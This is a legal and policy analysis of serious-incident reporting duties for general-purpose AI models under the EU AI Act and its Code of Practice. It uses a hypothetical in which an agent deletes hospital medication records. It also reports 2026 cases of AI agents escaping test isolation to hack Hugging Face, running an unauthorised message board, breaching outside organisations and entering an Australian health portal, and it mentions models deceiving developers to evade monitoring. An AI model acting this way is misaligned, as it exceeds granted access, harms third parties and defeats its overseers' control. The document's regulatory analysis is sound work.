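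The drafters probably intended the broad reading, since they would have had little reason to name the exfiltration of weights if providers had to report a theft only after it harmed someone. The Commission would still have trouble punishing a provider under Article 55(1)(c) for not reporting a theft that harmed nobody, particularly if the provider had not signed the Code. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) see a similar gap, arguing that providers had to report the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models but that future incidents may fall outside the duty.

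### How a signatory finds out

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to consider the example methods in Measure 3.5 for monitoring released models. One of these, which Hennis (2026) highlights in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use. Signatories only have to consider these methods, so they can reject some.

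Under the rest of the Measure, signatories must review other sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. To make reporting easier, they must also tell others, including users and companies that modify the model or build products on it, about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory, the AI Office or national authorities.

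Under recital (j), signatories also accept that they cannot wait until after an incident to start collecting information. By the time a company hears of one, the records may be scattered or overwritten. If Larkfield deletes its logs after 30 days and learns of a death after 40, it can no longer find out what its model told the victim.

### The nine items in a report

Measure 9.2 lists what signatories must track, document and report, to the best of their knowledge:

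1. when the incident started and ended, or the best estimate;
2. the harm, and the person or group that suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the material available on how the model was involved;
6. what the signatory has done or intends to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, which describes the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone circumvented;
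9. any patterns from monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses.

The first report needs only items 1 to 7. A signatory that lacks some of this information records what is missing and files anyway, so it has no reason to wait until it understands the cause. The level of detail depends on the incident's severity, and signatories may redact only what other EU law requires them to.

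The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The template's fields follow the list in Commitment 9. The Commission says the template is meant to make reporting consistent and transparent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). However, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which one would expect in a system of staged reports. A signatory can easily add this. The template also doesn't help a company decide whether it has had a serious incident, only describe one, and this is the bigger omission.

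### The deadlines

The Act requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days for models. Measure 9.3 of the Code sets such deadlines, which strictly bind only signatories, although the Commission could use them as a benchmark for other providers.

| Harm to which the model's involvement led | Initial report due within | Named in Article 3(49) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
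| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to mental or physical health, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |

The periods of 2, 10 and 15 days match those in Article 73 of the Act, which governs reports on high-risk AI systems. The Code adds the five-day period for cybersecurity. A death allows more time than a disruption, perhaps because a failing power grid can still get worse and the authorities may be able to help. The Code uses "business days" for other deadlines and plain "days" here, so weekends presumably count. Signatories may miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not describe.

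The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. If the signatory does not know that its model was involved, harm can therefore go unreported for months without breaching the deadline.

A signatory must report an incident if it establishes a causal relationship between its model and the harm, or suspects one "with reasonable likelihood", so it cannot wait for proof. But the deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the model's "involvement", which could come before any such suspicion. For example, a company might learn on Monday that a hospital with a failed computer system uses its model, and first suspect on Thursday that the model caused the failure. If the two-day deadline ran from Monday, it would expire before the company had anything to report. "Involvement" therefore probably means that the model appears to have played a role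 in the incident, not just that it was installed there. A careful signatory would still record both dates and explain which one it used.

After the first report, the signatory sends an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, with corrections and whatever it has learned about items 8 and 9. An incident is resolved once the signatory has adopted corrective measures to rectify the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. The final report, with all nine items, is due within 60 days after that. A signatory can therefore delay its final report indefinitely if the incident stays unresolved, but it must keep sending intermediate reports to the AI Office.

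Measure 9.4 requires signatories to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

### A hospital outage followed by a death

Larkfield supplies its model to Wardline, an invented software company that sells hospitals an assistant for managing patient records. On Monday 1 March 2027, the assistant is clearing out old files at a hospital when it deletes the current medication records and their backups. The hospital closes its emergency department for three days and never recovers the records.

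Wardline first suspects its own code. On Monday 8 March its engineers discover that Larkfield's model issued the deletion commands, and they tell Larkfield the same afternoon. Larkfield then has two days to submit its initial report, until Wednesday 10 March. The week that has already passed does not count towards the two days. Larkfield does not yet know why the model deleted the files, and says so in the report.

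On Friday 12 March, a patient dies after a doctor, working without the lost records, prescribes her a drug she was allergic to. Larkfield reads about the death in a local newspaper on Tuesday 16 March. The ten-day deadline applies because a connection is reasonably likely, even though the doctor may have forgotten to ask about allergies and nobody has proved that the missing records contributed to the death. Larkfield must therefore report the death by Friday 26 March.

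A death is a different harm from an outage and has its own deadline, so Larkfield must report it by 26 March, even if its next update on the outage is due later. It can cover both in one document if that document arrives by 26 March. The Code also lets signatories include several similar incidents in the reports on the first one, but that rule seems intended for repeated events, such as the same deletion at five hospitals.

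| Date in 2027 | What Larkfield owes |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Initial report on the outage |
| 26 March | Initial report on the death |
| 7 April and 5 May | Intermediate reports on both, every four weeks |
| 19 July | Final report, 60 days after Larkfield resolves the incident on 20 May |

By 20 May, Larkfield has changed the model to ask for confirmation before every deletion, helped the hospital rebuild what it could from pharmacy data, and reassessed the risk in other products. These steps should be enough for the incident to count as resolved. Larkfield must then keep the final report until at least July 2032.

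If the backups had survived and the hospital had restored everything the next morning, the disruption would hardly have been irreversible, and the two-day deadline would not have applied. If the patient had also come to no harm, Larkfield would probably have had no serious incident to report.

### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Hennis notes that the term does not appear in the Act. Under the Code, signatories consider information about near misses when they identify systemic risks, and a near miss can oblige them to reassess their Framework or update a Model Report.

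Commitment 9 mentions near misses only in item 9, as events that may help explain a serious incident. If no serious incident follows, the signatory keeps its record of the near miss, and Commitment 9 does not require the signatory to send it to anyone.

The Code does not require companies to report near misses, probably because Article 55(1)(c) requires reports only on serious incidents, which by definition involve harm. There is also a practical reason: people use the leading models so heavily that many outputs could have caused harm in slightly different circumstances, and an authority that received a report on each would struggle to find the important ones. Companies might also stop recording near misses if they had to report every one they recorded.

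The drawback is that the AI Office receives warnings late. Suppose that before March, Wardline's assistant had tried to delete current records at 40 other hospitals, and a confirmation prompt had stopped it every time. Larkfield might have seen the pattern, but the AI Office would have learned of it only from a report about the outage. Competing companies rarely tell each other about their mistakes, so only the AI Office could notice the same fault in several companies' models.

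In aviation, by contrast, a 2014 EU regulation requires pilots, air traffic controllers and others to report certain dangerous occurrences, including near collisions, generally within 72 hours and even if nobody is hurt. Aviation has detailed lists of these occurrences, but AI does not yet. A less burdensome option for AI would be a quarterly total of near misses by type, with details only of the worst.

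### Proving that the model contributed

Article 3(49) covers indirect causes, so in principle it applies when a model wrote part of the malicious software used in an attack on a hospital. In practice, the police who examine the software do not see the conversation in which the attacker wrote it, and the provider, which has the conversation, may not know about the attack. The attacker may also have used several models, or written much of the code without help.

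Deaths of users raise the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. Some of them will die whatever the model writes, and the company will usually not find out. Even if a family shares the conversations, experts may disagree on whether the model encouraged the person, made no difference, or delayed the death.

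The Code lowers the standard of proof. A signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion, and the initial report describes the available material without having to settle the question. This seems right for a system meant to warn the authorities early. But the Code does not specify what probability counts as a "reasonable likelihood". One company might report at 20% and another at 60%, and the more cautious company's model would then appear more dangerous.

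### Harm that a signatory does not see

Larkfield heard of the outage after a week because Wardline investigated and then called. Many downstream companies would neither investigate nor call. They may not know which component failed, or may fear that a report will expose them to a lawsuit. Some customers also have contracts under which the model provider keeps none of their data, so the provider cannot check for itself.

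Measure 9.1 requires signatories to tell these companies about reporting channels, but it cannot make the companies use them. Article 73 will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Since the Omnibus has postponed most of the rules for such systems, many downstream companies will probably not have to report incidents for some time. A signatory could fill part of the gap by contract, for example by requiring customers such as hospitals, banks and power companies to notify it of any suspected harm within 24 hours. Recital (e) envisages agreements to share information, but the Code does not require such a clause.

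Because the reporting deadlines run from when a signatory becomes aware of an incident, they also create an incentive not to look for incidents. A company that monitors its model closely will become aware of more incidents, file more reports and attract more questions than one that monitors little. The Code counters this mainly by requiring signatories to look for incidents. A signatory that ignored press coverage of deaths involving its model would breach Measure 9.1 even if it never became "aware" in the sense of Measure 9.3. This duty is easier to enforce against a company that overlooked a newspaper article than against one that chose weak monitoring software.

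The AI Office can also receive information without the signatory's help. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider. They can report anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain separately, under Article 89(2), that its provider has infringed the Act. The general complaints tool does not cover the obligations of model providers.

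Recital (j) states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to make reporting less damaging for companies. Hennis thinks this removes an obvious reason for companies to argue that an ambiguous event falls below the threshold. act legal compares the principle to notifying data breaches under EU data protection law, where a report does not automatically lead to a penalty, but doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

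The doubt is reasonable because the recital does not grant immunity. Under item 8, the signatory has to describe safeguards that failed, and the Commission could use that description as evidence that the company had not mitigated the risk. Aviation law, with some exceptions, requires EU governments not to bring proceedings over unintentional violations that they learn about only from a report. The Code has no equivalent, but the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act cover what signatories send to the AI Office, which gives them some protection from publicity.

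### "Serious" and "irreversible" without thresholds

A company that investigates an incident thoroughly and in good faith may still not know whether it must report it. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined, and that industry has broadly criticised this. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an article on the rules for high-risk systems, likewise asks how to assess consistently when an incident becomes serious.

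The word "irreversible" may cause the most trouble, because most hospitals, railways and power companies eventually recover from an outage. Taken literally, it would exclude a ransomware attack that paralysed a city's hospitals for two weeks, unless the attack also caused one of the other harms. A more sensible reading would cover outages with consequences that nobody could undo, such as cancelled operations, but the text applies "irreversible" to the disruption itself.

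The most detailed official guidance on reporting serious incidents is written for companies other than model providers. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on Article 73. The draft expressly excludes the reports that model providers owe under Article 55(1)(c). The Commission said the draft was meant to clarify definitions and offer practical examples, and took comments until 7 November. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), permanence is one factor in the draft's test for harm to property, and for environmental harm the draft refers to EU directives that presume irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

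A signatory can reasonably borrow from this draft, because the reporting duties for high-risk systems and for models both use the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49). Recital (i) also requires signatories to interpret the Code in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. But the draft's examples for high-risk systems would not settle questions specific to models, such as whether a theft of weights counts as a serious incident. The Commission does not appear to have issued comparable guidance for models in 2026, so the November 2025 template remains the main official aid.

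Press reports from September 2026 show that the threshold for reporting is uncertain. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis compared the event with each harm in Article 3(49) and found no death, no infrastructure failure, no known infringement of fundamental rights and nothing close to serious harm to property. Yet CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* quotes a Commission spokesperson on a report OpenAI had sent about the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published eleven days later, states that OpenAI did not report the incident.

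The two accounts may differ on what counts as a formal report. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed no report on a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, and infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly. If CNA is right about the wiki, OpenAI did more than the text of the Act requires in at least one case. The AI Office has not published the reports or its response to them, so outsiders cannot tell which interpretation it prefers.

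### California and New York

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September with SB 53. New York also followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.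 The last category, which doesn't require harm, applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026, bringing it close to the Californian law. But the RAISE Act's main reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

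In the hospital case, the Code requires Larkfield to report the outage within two days and the death within ten. Under California's SB 53, a single death would be reportable only if the deletion amounted to a loss of control over the model, which Larkfield could dispute. SB 53 would also not require Larkfield to report a theft of its weights that caused no death or injury, whereas the Code probably requires a report within five days.

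California would require a report if a model deceived its own developers during ordinary work and the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if it was caught before anyone was hurt. Under the Code, the same event would be at most a near miss. A company subject to both could send the AI Office a copy of its Californian report, but Commitment 9 does not require it to.

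## Whether the duties reach models still in testing

The hospital assistant in the example above was in commercial use, so the Act clearly applied to the model inside it. But the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during tests. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the developer platform Hugging Face. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Lawyers and the Commission disagree about whether the Act governs such events.

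### Where the Act and the Code begin

The Act places its duties on providers that put general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes any "research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

In recital (a) of the Code, signatories accept that they should manage systemic risk along the entire model lifecycle, expressly including development before release. Some of the Measures would make little sense if the duties began only at release. For example, signatories run lighter evaluations at set points during training, and Commitment 6 requires them to protect the parameters of a model that is still being trained.

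Signing the Code cannot extend the scope of the AI Act, so only the Act determines whether the Commission could fine a signatory for neglecting the Code's duties for an unreleased model.

### The argument that unreleased models are covered

The duty to mitigate risk in Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from a model's "development". Recital 114 adds that providers should evaluate their models "in particular" before first placing them on the market, and should take measures along the entire lifecycle. Since providers are expected to test for dangerous capabilities before release, their duties presumably include running those tests safely.

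At least one duty applies before release. Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. According to Recital 112, companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for model providers support the same reading. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data, and includes any further development by the same provider, before or after release. Some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, for instance if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the law, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

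Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, holds the broad view. In an interview on 9 October 2026, she said that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models (reported in Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*). Among scholars, Bastians and Herbosch come closest to this view, because they think the Act required a report on the Hugging Face breach.

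### The argument that they are not

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, also quotes him as saying the law never envisaged agents escaping during tests.

Some of the people who wrote the law agree with his reading of it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and three other members complained in September that the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. They said this left people and companies in Europe at the mercy of dangerous experiments, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026). A negotiator's later opinion doesn't bind a court, but Benifei would have had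 good reason to claim that the rules cover this work if he thought the text supported it.

The recitals also offer weaker support than they first appear to. Recital 97 states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations, but its next sentence excludes from the definition models used solely for research, development and prototyping before release. In any case, recitals cannot override an article that contradicts them.

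The pre-release duties also don't prove much about whether the Act covers models still in testing. A company must have evaluated a model by the day it goes on sale, so it has to do the evaluation earlier. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, describes the Act in roughly this way in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, saying that developers need "to have addressed" the safety risks by the time a model reaches the market. On this view, recital 114 sets conditions for release, and a developer that never released its model would owe nothing under Article 55, even if it tested the model recklessly.

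The narrow reading of the Act seems better for a model that has never been released. Article 2(8) explicitly names testing, while the broad reading relies on recitals and one word in Article 55. Article 2(8) still requires companies to follow other EU law when testing, which narrows the gap in regulation. Pandit points to the rules on cybersecurity and data protection, but those rules do not require a company to tell the AI Office anything.

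### The Commission's test of escape and effect

Other Commission representatives have taken a narrower position than Virkkunen. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the law can be enforced "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. An official who spoke anonymously to Euronews said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its testing environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports the same statement and says that such a broad interpretation could lead to the first court battles with the companies.

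Regnier and the official would probably reach the same conclusion in most cases, since both require an effect in the EU. Virkkunen's formula has no such condition, so it would also cover a badly secured test that harmed nobody only by luck.

According to Euronews, the Commission compares an escaped model to a virus that leaks from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but if the Act starts to apply only when the model gets out, the provider had no duty under the Act to keep it in. Every duty in Article 55 except incident reporting is preventive, so only the reporting duty can sensibly begin at the moment of escape.

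The test is also hard to find in the text. Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose. An agent that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment is not in such a trial. One could also argue that the provider has put the escaped agent "into service". Scannell calls that "a bit of a stretch", with good reason, because putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, and nobody supplied the escaped agent.

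### Released models in the same tests

The Commission may not need to apply its test to the Hugging Face breach. Article 2(8) excludes only activity before a model is placed on the market, and companies also test models they already sell. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that two OpenAI models powered the agents that compromised Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, identified one of them as Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. Scannell's objection depends on the assumption that the incidents came before the models reached the market, which looks wrong for Sol.

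OpenAI could reply that it was testing something other than the product. Evaluators often run a version with fewer safeguards than customers get, and in this case a second model was working alongside Sol. The Commission's guidelines help it here. Suppose Larkfield sells a model and tests three others internally:

- the same model with its safeguards switched off;
- a version that Larkfield has trained further on computer code;
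- a new model from a fresh pre-training run.

Under the guidelines, the first two belong to the lifecycle of the model already on sale, so Larkfield's duties still apply to them. The third is a new model, and Article 2(8) exempts Larkfield from those duties for it until release. If all three took part in the same break-in, Larkfield would have to report the event because of the first two, and could hardly describe it accurately without including what the third did.

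The position of Anthropic's models is more complicated. In "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", Anadolu Agency (July 2026) identified the models involved as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic sells Opus models commercially, but the breaches went back to April, so the answer for Opus 4.7 depends on whether it was on sale in the EU on the day of its test. The case for exclusion is strongest for the internal model.

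Mythos 5 falls in between, because only a limited number of partners had access to it, according to Știrile ProTV's *UE a discutat cu OpenAI şi Anthropic după incidentele cibernetice*. Supplying a model to a few business partners can still count as making it available, but only if it happens in the EU. Boursorama reports that the US government had tightly restricted the distribution of Anthropic's Mythos outside the United States, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test the model. If no partner in the EU had access to Mythos 5 when the breach occurred, one of the most capable models involved would have been outside the Act.

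This is awkward because two companies could have identical accidents and only the one whose model was already on the market would have to report it. A developer also has the fewest duties for its most dangerous model if it keeps that model in-house.

### Hugging Face

The attack took place between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, a first report would have been due by Saturday 25 July.

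OpenAI may well have met the deadline. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on Friday 31 July that they were in talks with both companies. One official said that the two providers had informed the Commission bilaterally before the incidents became public. OpenAI's role was public by 28 July, when Stan wrote about it, so on the official's account the company was at most three days late. The Commission has not said when the briefing took place or whether it contained the seven items that a first report needs. A telephone call would not have met the Code's requirements, however early it came.

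Financial Express describes the briefings as voluntary. If the Commission saw them that way too, it did not yet think the companies were fulfilling a legal duty by giving them. By November, however, Virkkunen was telling Portuguese journalists that the companies always have to report incidents, and when they asked whether the two firms had done so, she said yes, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

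The breach raises harder questions about monitoring than about reporting. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Yet OpenAI identified its agents only a week after the attack ended, four days after the victim had gone public. The Code's reporting deadline runs only from when a provider becomes aware of an incident, so it was no help during that week.

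As for security, the isolated environment failed, and the Code lists isolation among its controls against models acting as insider threats. One failure does not prove that the control was inadequate, since any barrier can have an unknown flaw. But OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, and a company running that kind of test should expect them to try to break out and have someone watching for attempts.

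To assess responsibility, the AI Office would want to know who had approved the test, who could have stopped it, and whether either of them reported to the people who needed its results. Under the Code's model arrangement, an executive outside research would have conducted or supervised the evaluation. Someone might then have intervened sooner, but the executive would still have needed an alert to act on.

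### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic announced its breaches on 30 July, after it had reviewed more than 141,000 tests. The date it discovered them is less certain. If Anthropic first learned of them on or after 25 July, it met the five-day deadline by telling the Commission before the announcement. If it had found one breach in mid-July, early in the review, the deadline for reporting that breach would have passed before the review was complete, and the unfinished review would not have excused a late report.

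Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that ran the evaluations, for leaving the models connected to the internet. It maintained that Claude had not escaped its testing environment or deliberately tried to.

If that is right, the incident does not fit the Commission's test very well. The anonymous official spoke of a model that "escapes", but these models did not have to break out. Regnier's phrase, a loss of control, fits better, because Anthropic did not know what its models were doing. It is also unclear whether the incident met his condition of affecting the EU's internal market, since Anthropic did not name the three organisations. Hugging Face is a clearer case, because the attack affected its customers in the EU.

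Anthropic and Irregular could each reasonably have believed that the other had closed the connection. Hiring Irregular did not relieve Anthropic of its own duties. The more a signatory relies on outside evaluators, the more its safety depends on contracts and on somebody checking the set-up.

Anthropic's monitoring was poor for months and then apparently thorough. Anthropic had the records of its tests and could search them, as recital (j) of the Code calls for. But nobody noticed the earliest breach, in April, until the review.

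### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was slower to notify the government in a third case. It learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later.

| Incident | When the company knew | First report due at five days | Whom it told, and when | Effect in the EU |
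|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 25 July | The Commission, before OpenAI's role became public | Yes, on customers |
| Anthropic's tests | By 30 July | 4 August at the latest | The Commission, before the announcement of 30 July | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | August | Between 6 August and 5 September | The Australian government, on 10 September | None known |

The comparison is not exact, because the Code's deadline applies to reports to the AI Office, not to Australia's government. OpenAI had also been in touch with the Commission since at least July, whereas a company might go through lawyers and diplomats to contact a foreign government department, as the affected party was. Still, the department needed the information more urgently than any regulator in Brussels, because it was the one that could close the portal and check whose records the agent had seen.

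The Medicare incident presents the AI Office with the opposite problem from the Hugging Face incident. Any failure to report within five days would have occurred after 2 August, when the Commission could already impose fines. But an intrusion into an Australian portal has no obvious effect on the EU market, so it would fall outside the Commission's own test. However, the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) has no territorial limit, and a released model that breaks into a health portal in Canberra could do the same in Vienna. A careful signatory would report the intrusion, but it is doubtful that the Commission could require it to.

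### Conduct before 2 August 2026

The Hugging Face attack happened almost a year after the Article 55 duties began to apply, but three weeks before the Commission could enforce them. Soares quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

A fine for the July attack itself looks unlikely to survive in court. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, and in July 2026 there was no fine for breaching Article 55. The EU courts have applied the principle of non-retroactivity to the Commission's fines in competition cases. The Commission could answer that the conduct was already unlawful and that only the means of enforcement were missing, but a fine on that basis is close to what the Charter prohibits.

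The July events can still have consequences. If the weaknesses behind them lasted beyond 2 August, the later period could count as a separate infringement. A company that had not repaired its isolation by September could not defend itself by showing that the isolation was equally weak in July. Reports that fell due later are also open to enforcement. If OpenAI had filed a first report on 25 July, the next one under the Code would have been due on 22 August. The Commission may also ask about events from before August, and can fine a company that gives a misleading answer now.

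WSGR Data Advisor (2026) also describes a transition period for older models, but this would not help the two companies much because the models in question were newer.

### What the Commission has done since October

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats the claim that the AI Office found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient and so sent formal requests for information. She adds that her outlet had not verified the report.

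Virkkunen's later account is less dramatic. The requests she described in October went to providers of the most advanced models in general. On Friday 6 November, the Commission sent questions specifically about the incidents, and only to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that a spokesperson later added another subject, reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

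In November, the regulator was still asking these basic questions about events in July. Virkkunen said that the reports received did not give a complete picture, that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes seemed unaware of what their agents were doing. If she is right about the companies, some incidents will never trigger a reporting deadline.

The questions also cover the time before release, but they don't settle whether the Act does. A company can answer them and still deny that it was obliged to, and both the company and the Commission have an interest in avoiding a dispute about jurisdiction while the public is worried about AI companies' agents. Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations next. An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations, summarised by Uuk, urges the Commission to go further if necessary,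 up to fines and removal from the market. By 24 November the Commission had reported no outcome, and no court had considered whether its test of escape and effect is legally correct.

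## What signatories must hand over as evidence

The Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic which of their models had caused incidents, because the reports it already held left gaps. Signatories must also give the AI Office some documents without being asked, chiefly the company-wide Framework and the Model Reports on particular models. Both concern the models more than the organisation behind them, so the AI Office routinely receives a detailed account of a signatory's security but perhaps only a sentence or two about its risk budget and culture.

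### The Framework

Measure 1.1 requires the Framework to describe at a high level how the company assesses and mitigates systemic risk, including measures it has planned but not yet implemented. Samwald and colleagues add four specific items: when the company runs lighter evaluations during development, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and how it updates the Framework. Only the item on responsibility directly concerns the duties in Commitment 8.

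A Framework counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals the company's governance rules require. The company must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold for systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. For example, a company that notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and releases its model on 6 September must confirm its Framework by 31 May and share it by 7 June.

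Signatories must also send updates to the AI Office within five business days of confirming them, but the Code sets no fixed deadline for confirmation. Suppose Larkfield's chief risk officer resigns and the head of research takes over his duties. The Framework is out of date that day, and Measure 1.3 requires Larkfield to keep it current. But the five days start only when Larkfield approves the new text, which could take months if the board has doubts about the arrangement.

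The Framework's high-level description probably has to mention at least how the company allocates resources, promotes a healthy risk culture and handles incidents, though this is debatable. The Code's glossary explicitly counts "governance mitigations" as mitigations and assigns them to Commitments 1 and 7 to 10. METR takes "mitigations" to mean only safety and security measures, so it reads the requirement as covering only Commitments 2 to 6. Even on the broader reading, a signatory could comply with one bland sentence on each topic.

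### The Framework assessment

A signatory must assess its Framework at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market. It must do this sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as a serious incident, has materially undermined the Framework or the signatory's adherence to it. The signatory judges whether its processes suit its current models and the way it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also records any times it did not follow the Framework and why, and makes a plan if this could happen again.

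The record of non-adherence is probably the most revealing organisational document that the Code requires. It could show that Larkfield released a model before the chief risk officer had finished his assessment, or that the board's risk committee had missed two meetings. Yet Measure 1.4 requires signatories to share only the Framework and its updates, not the Framework assessment, which contains this record. METR's example Framework goes further than the Code in many places, but it does not include a commitment to share the Framework assessment either.

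A reasonable argument for not sending the annual assessment to the regulator automatically is that employees may then describe failures more frankly. But unless the AI Office asks for the assessment or the company changes its Framework in response, the Office may not learn that the company has broken its own rules. The Office can at least work out when to ask, because it knows when the company released its model. For a model released in autumn 2025, the first annual assessment was due in autumn 2026.

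### The Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place the model on the market. They may redact only what national security laws require. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version explains why the signatory is releasing the model and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the section on security, so the AI Office could wait until three weeks after release to learn in detail how the signatory protects the model.

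The full report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures in place, any replacements for the Code's listed controls, and how far the measures follow relevant standards.

Signatories also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request, so that others can interpret the results independently. The Code requires no equivalent sample of how the organisation operates. The AI Office would learn a good deal about how a company treats concerns from five random cases from its internal reporting channel, with names removed.

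Two of the required items concern the organisation. The company must describe how it decided to proceed with the model, including any influence from outsiders, and what access and other resources it gave evaluation teams. It does not have to name the decision-makers or report objections. The item on resources leaves out risk officers, auditors and board committees, although Measure 8.2 covers all of them.

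Signatories must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, but they do not have to attach governance audits. If Larkfield hires an audit firm to check whether its board receives accurate information about risk, Larkfield does not have to hand over the findings unless the AI Office asks for them.

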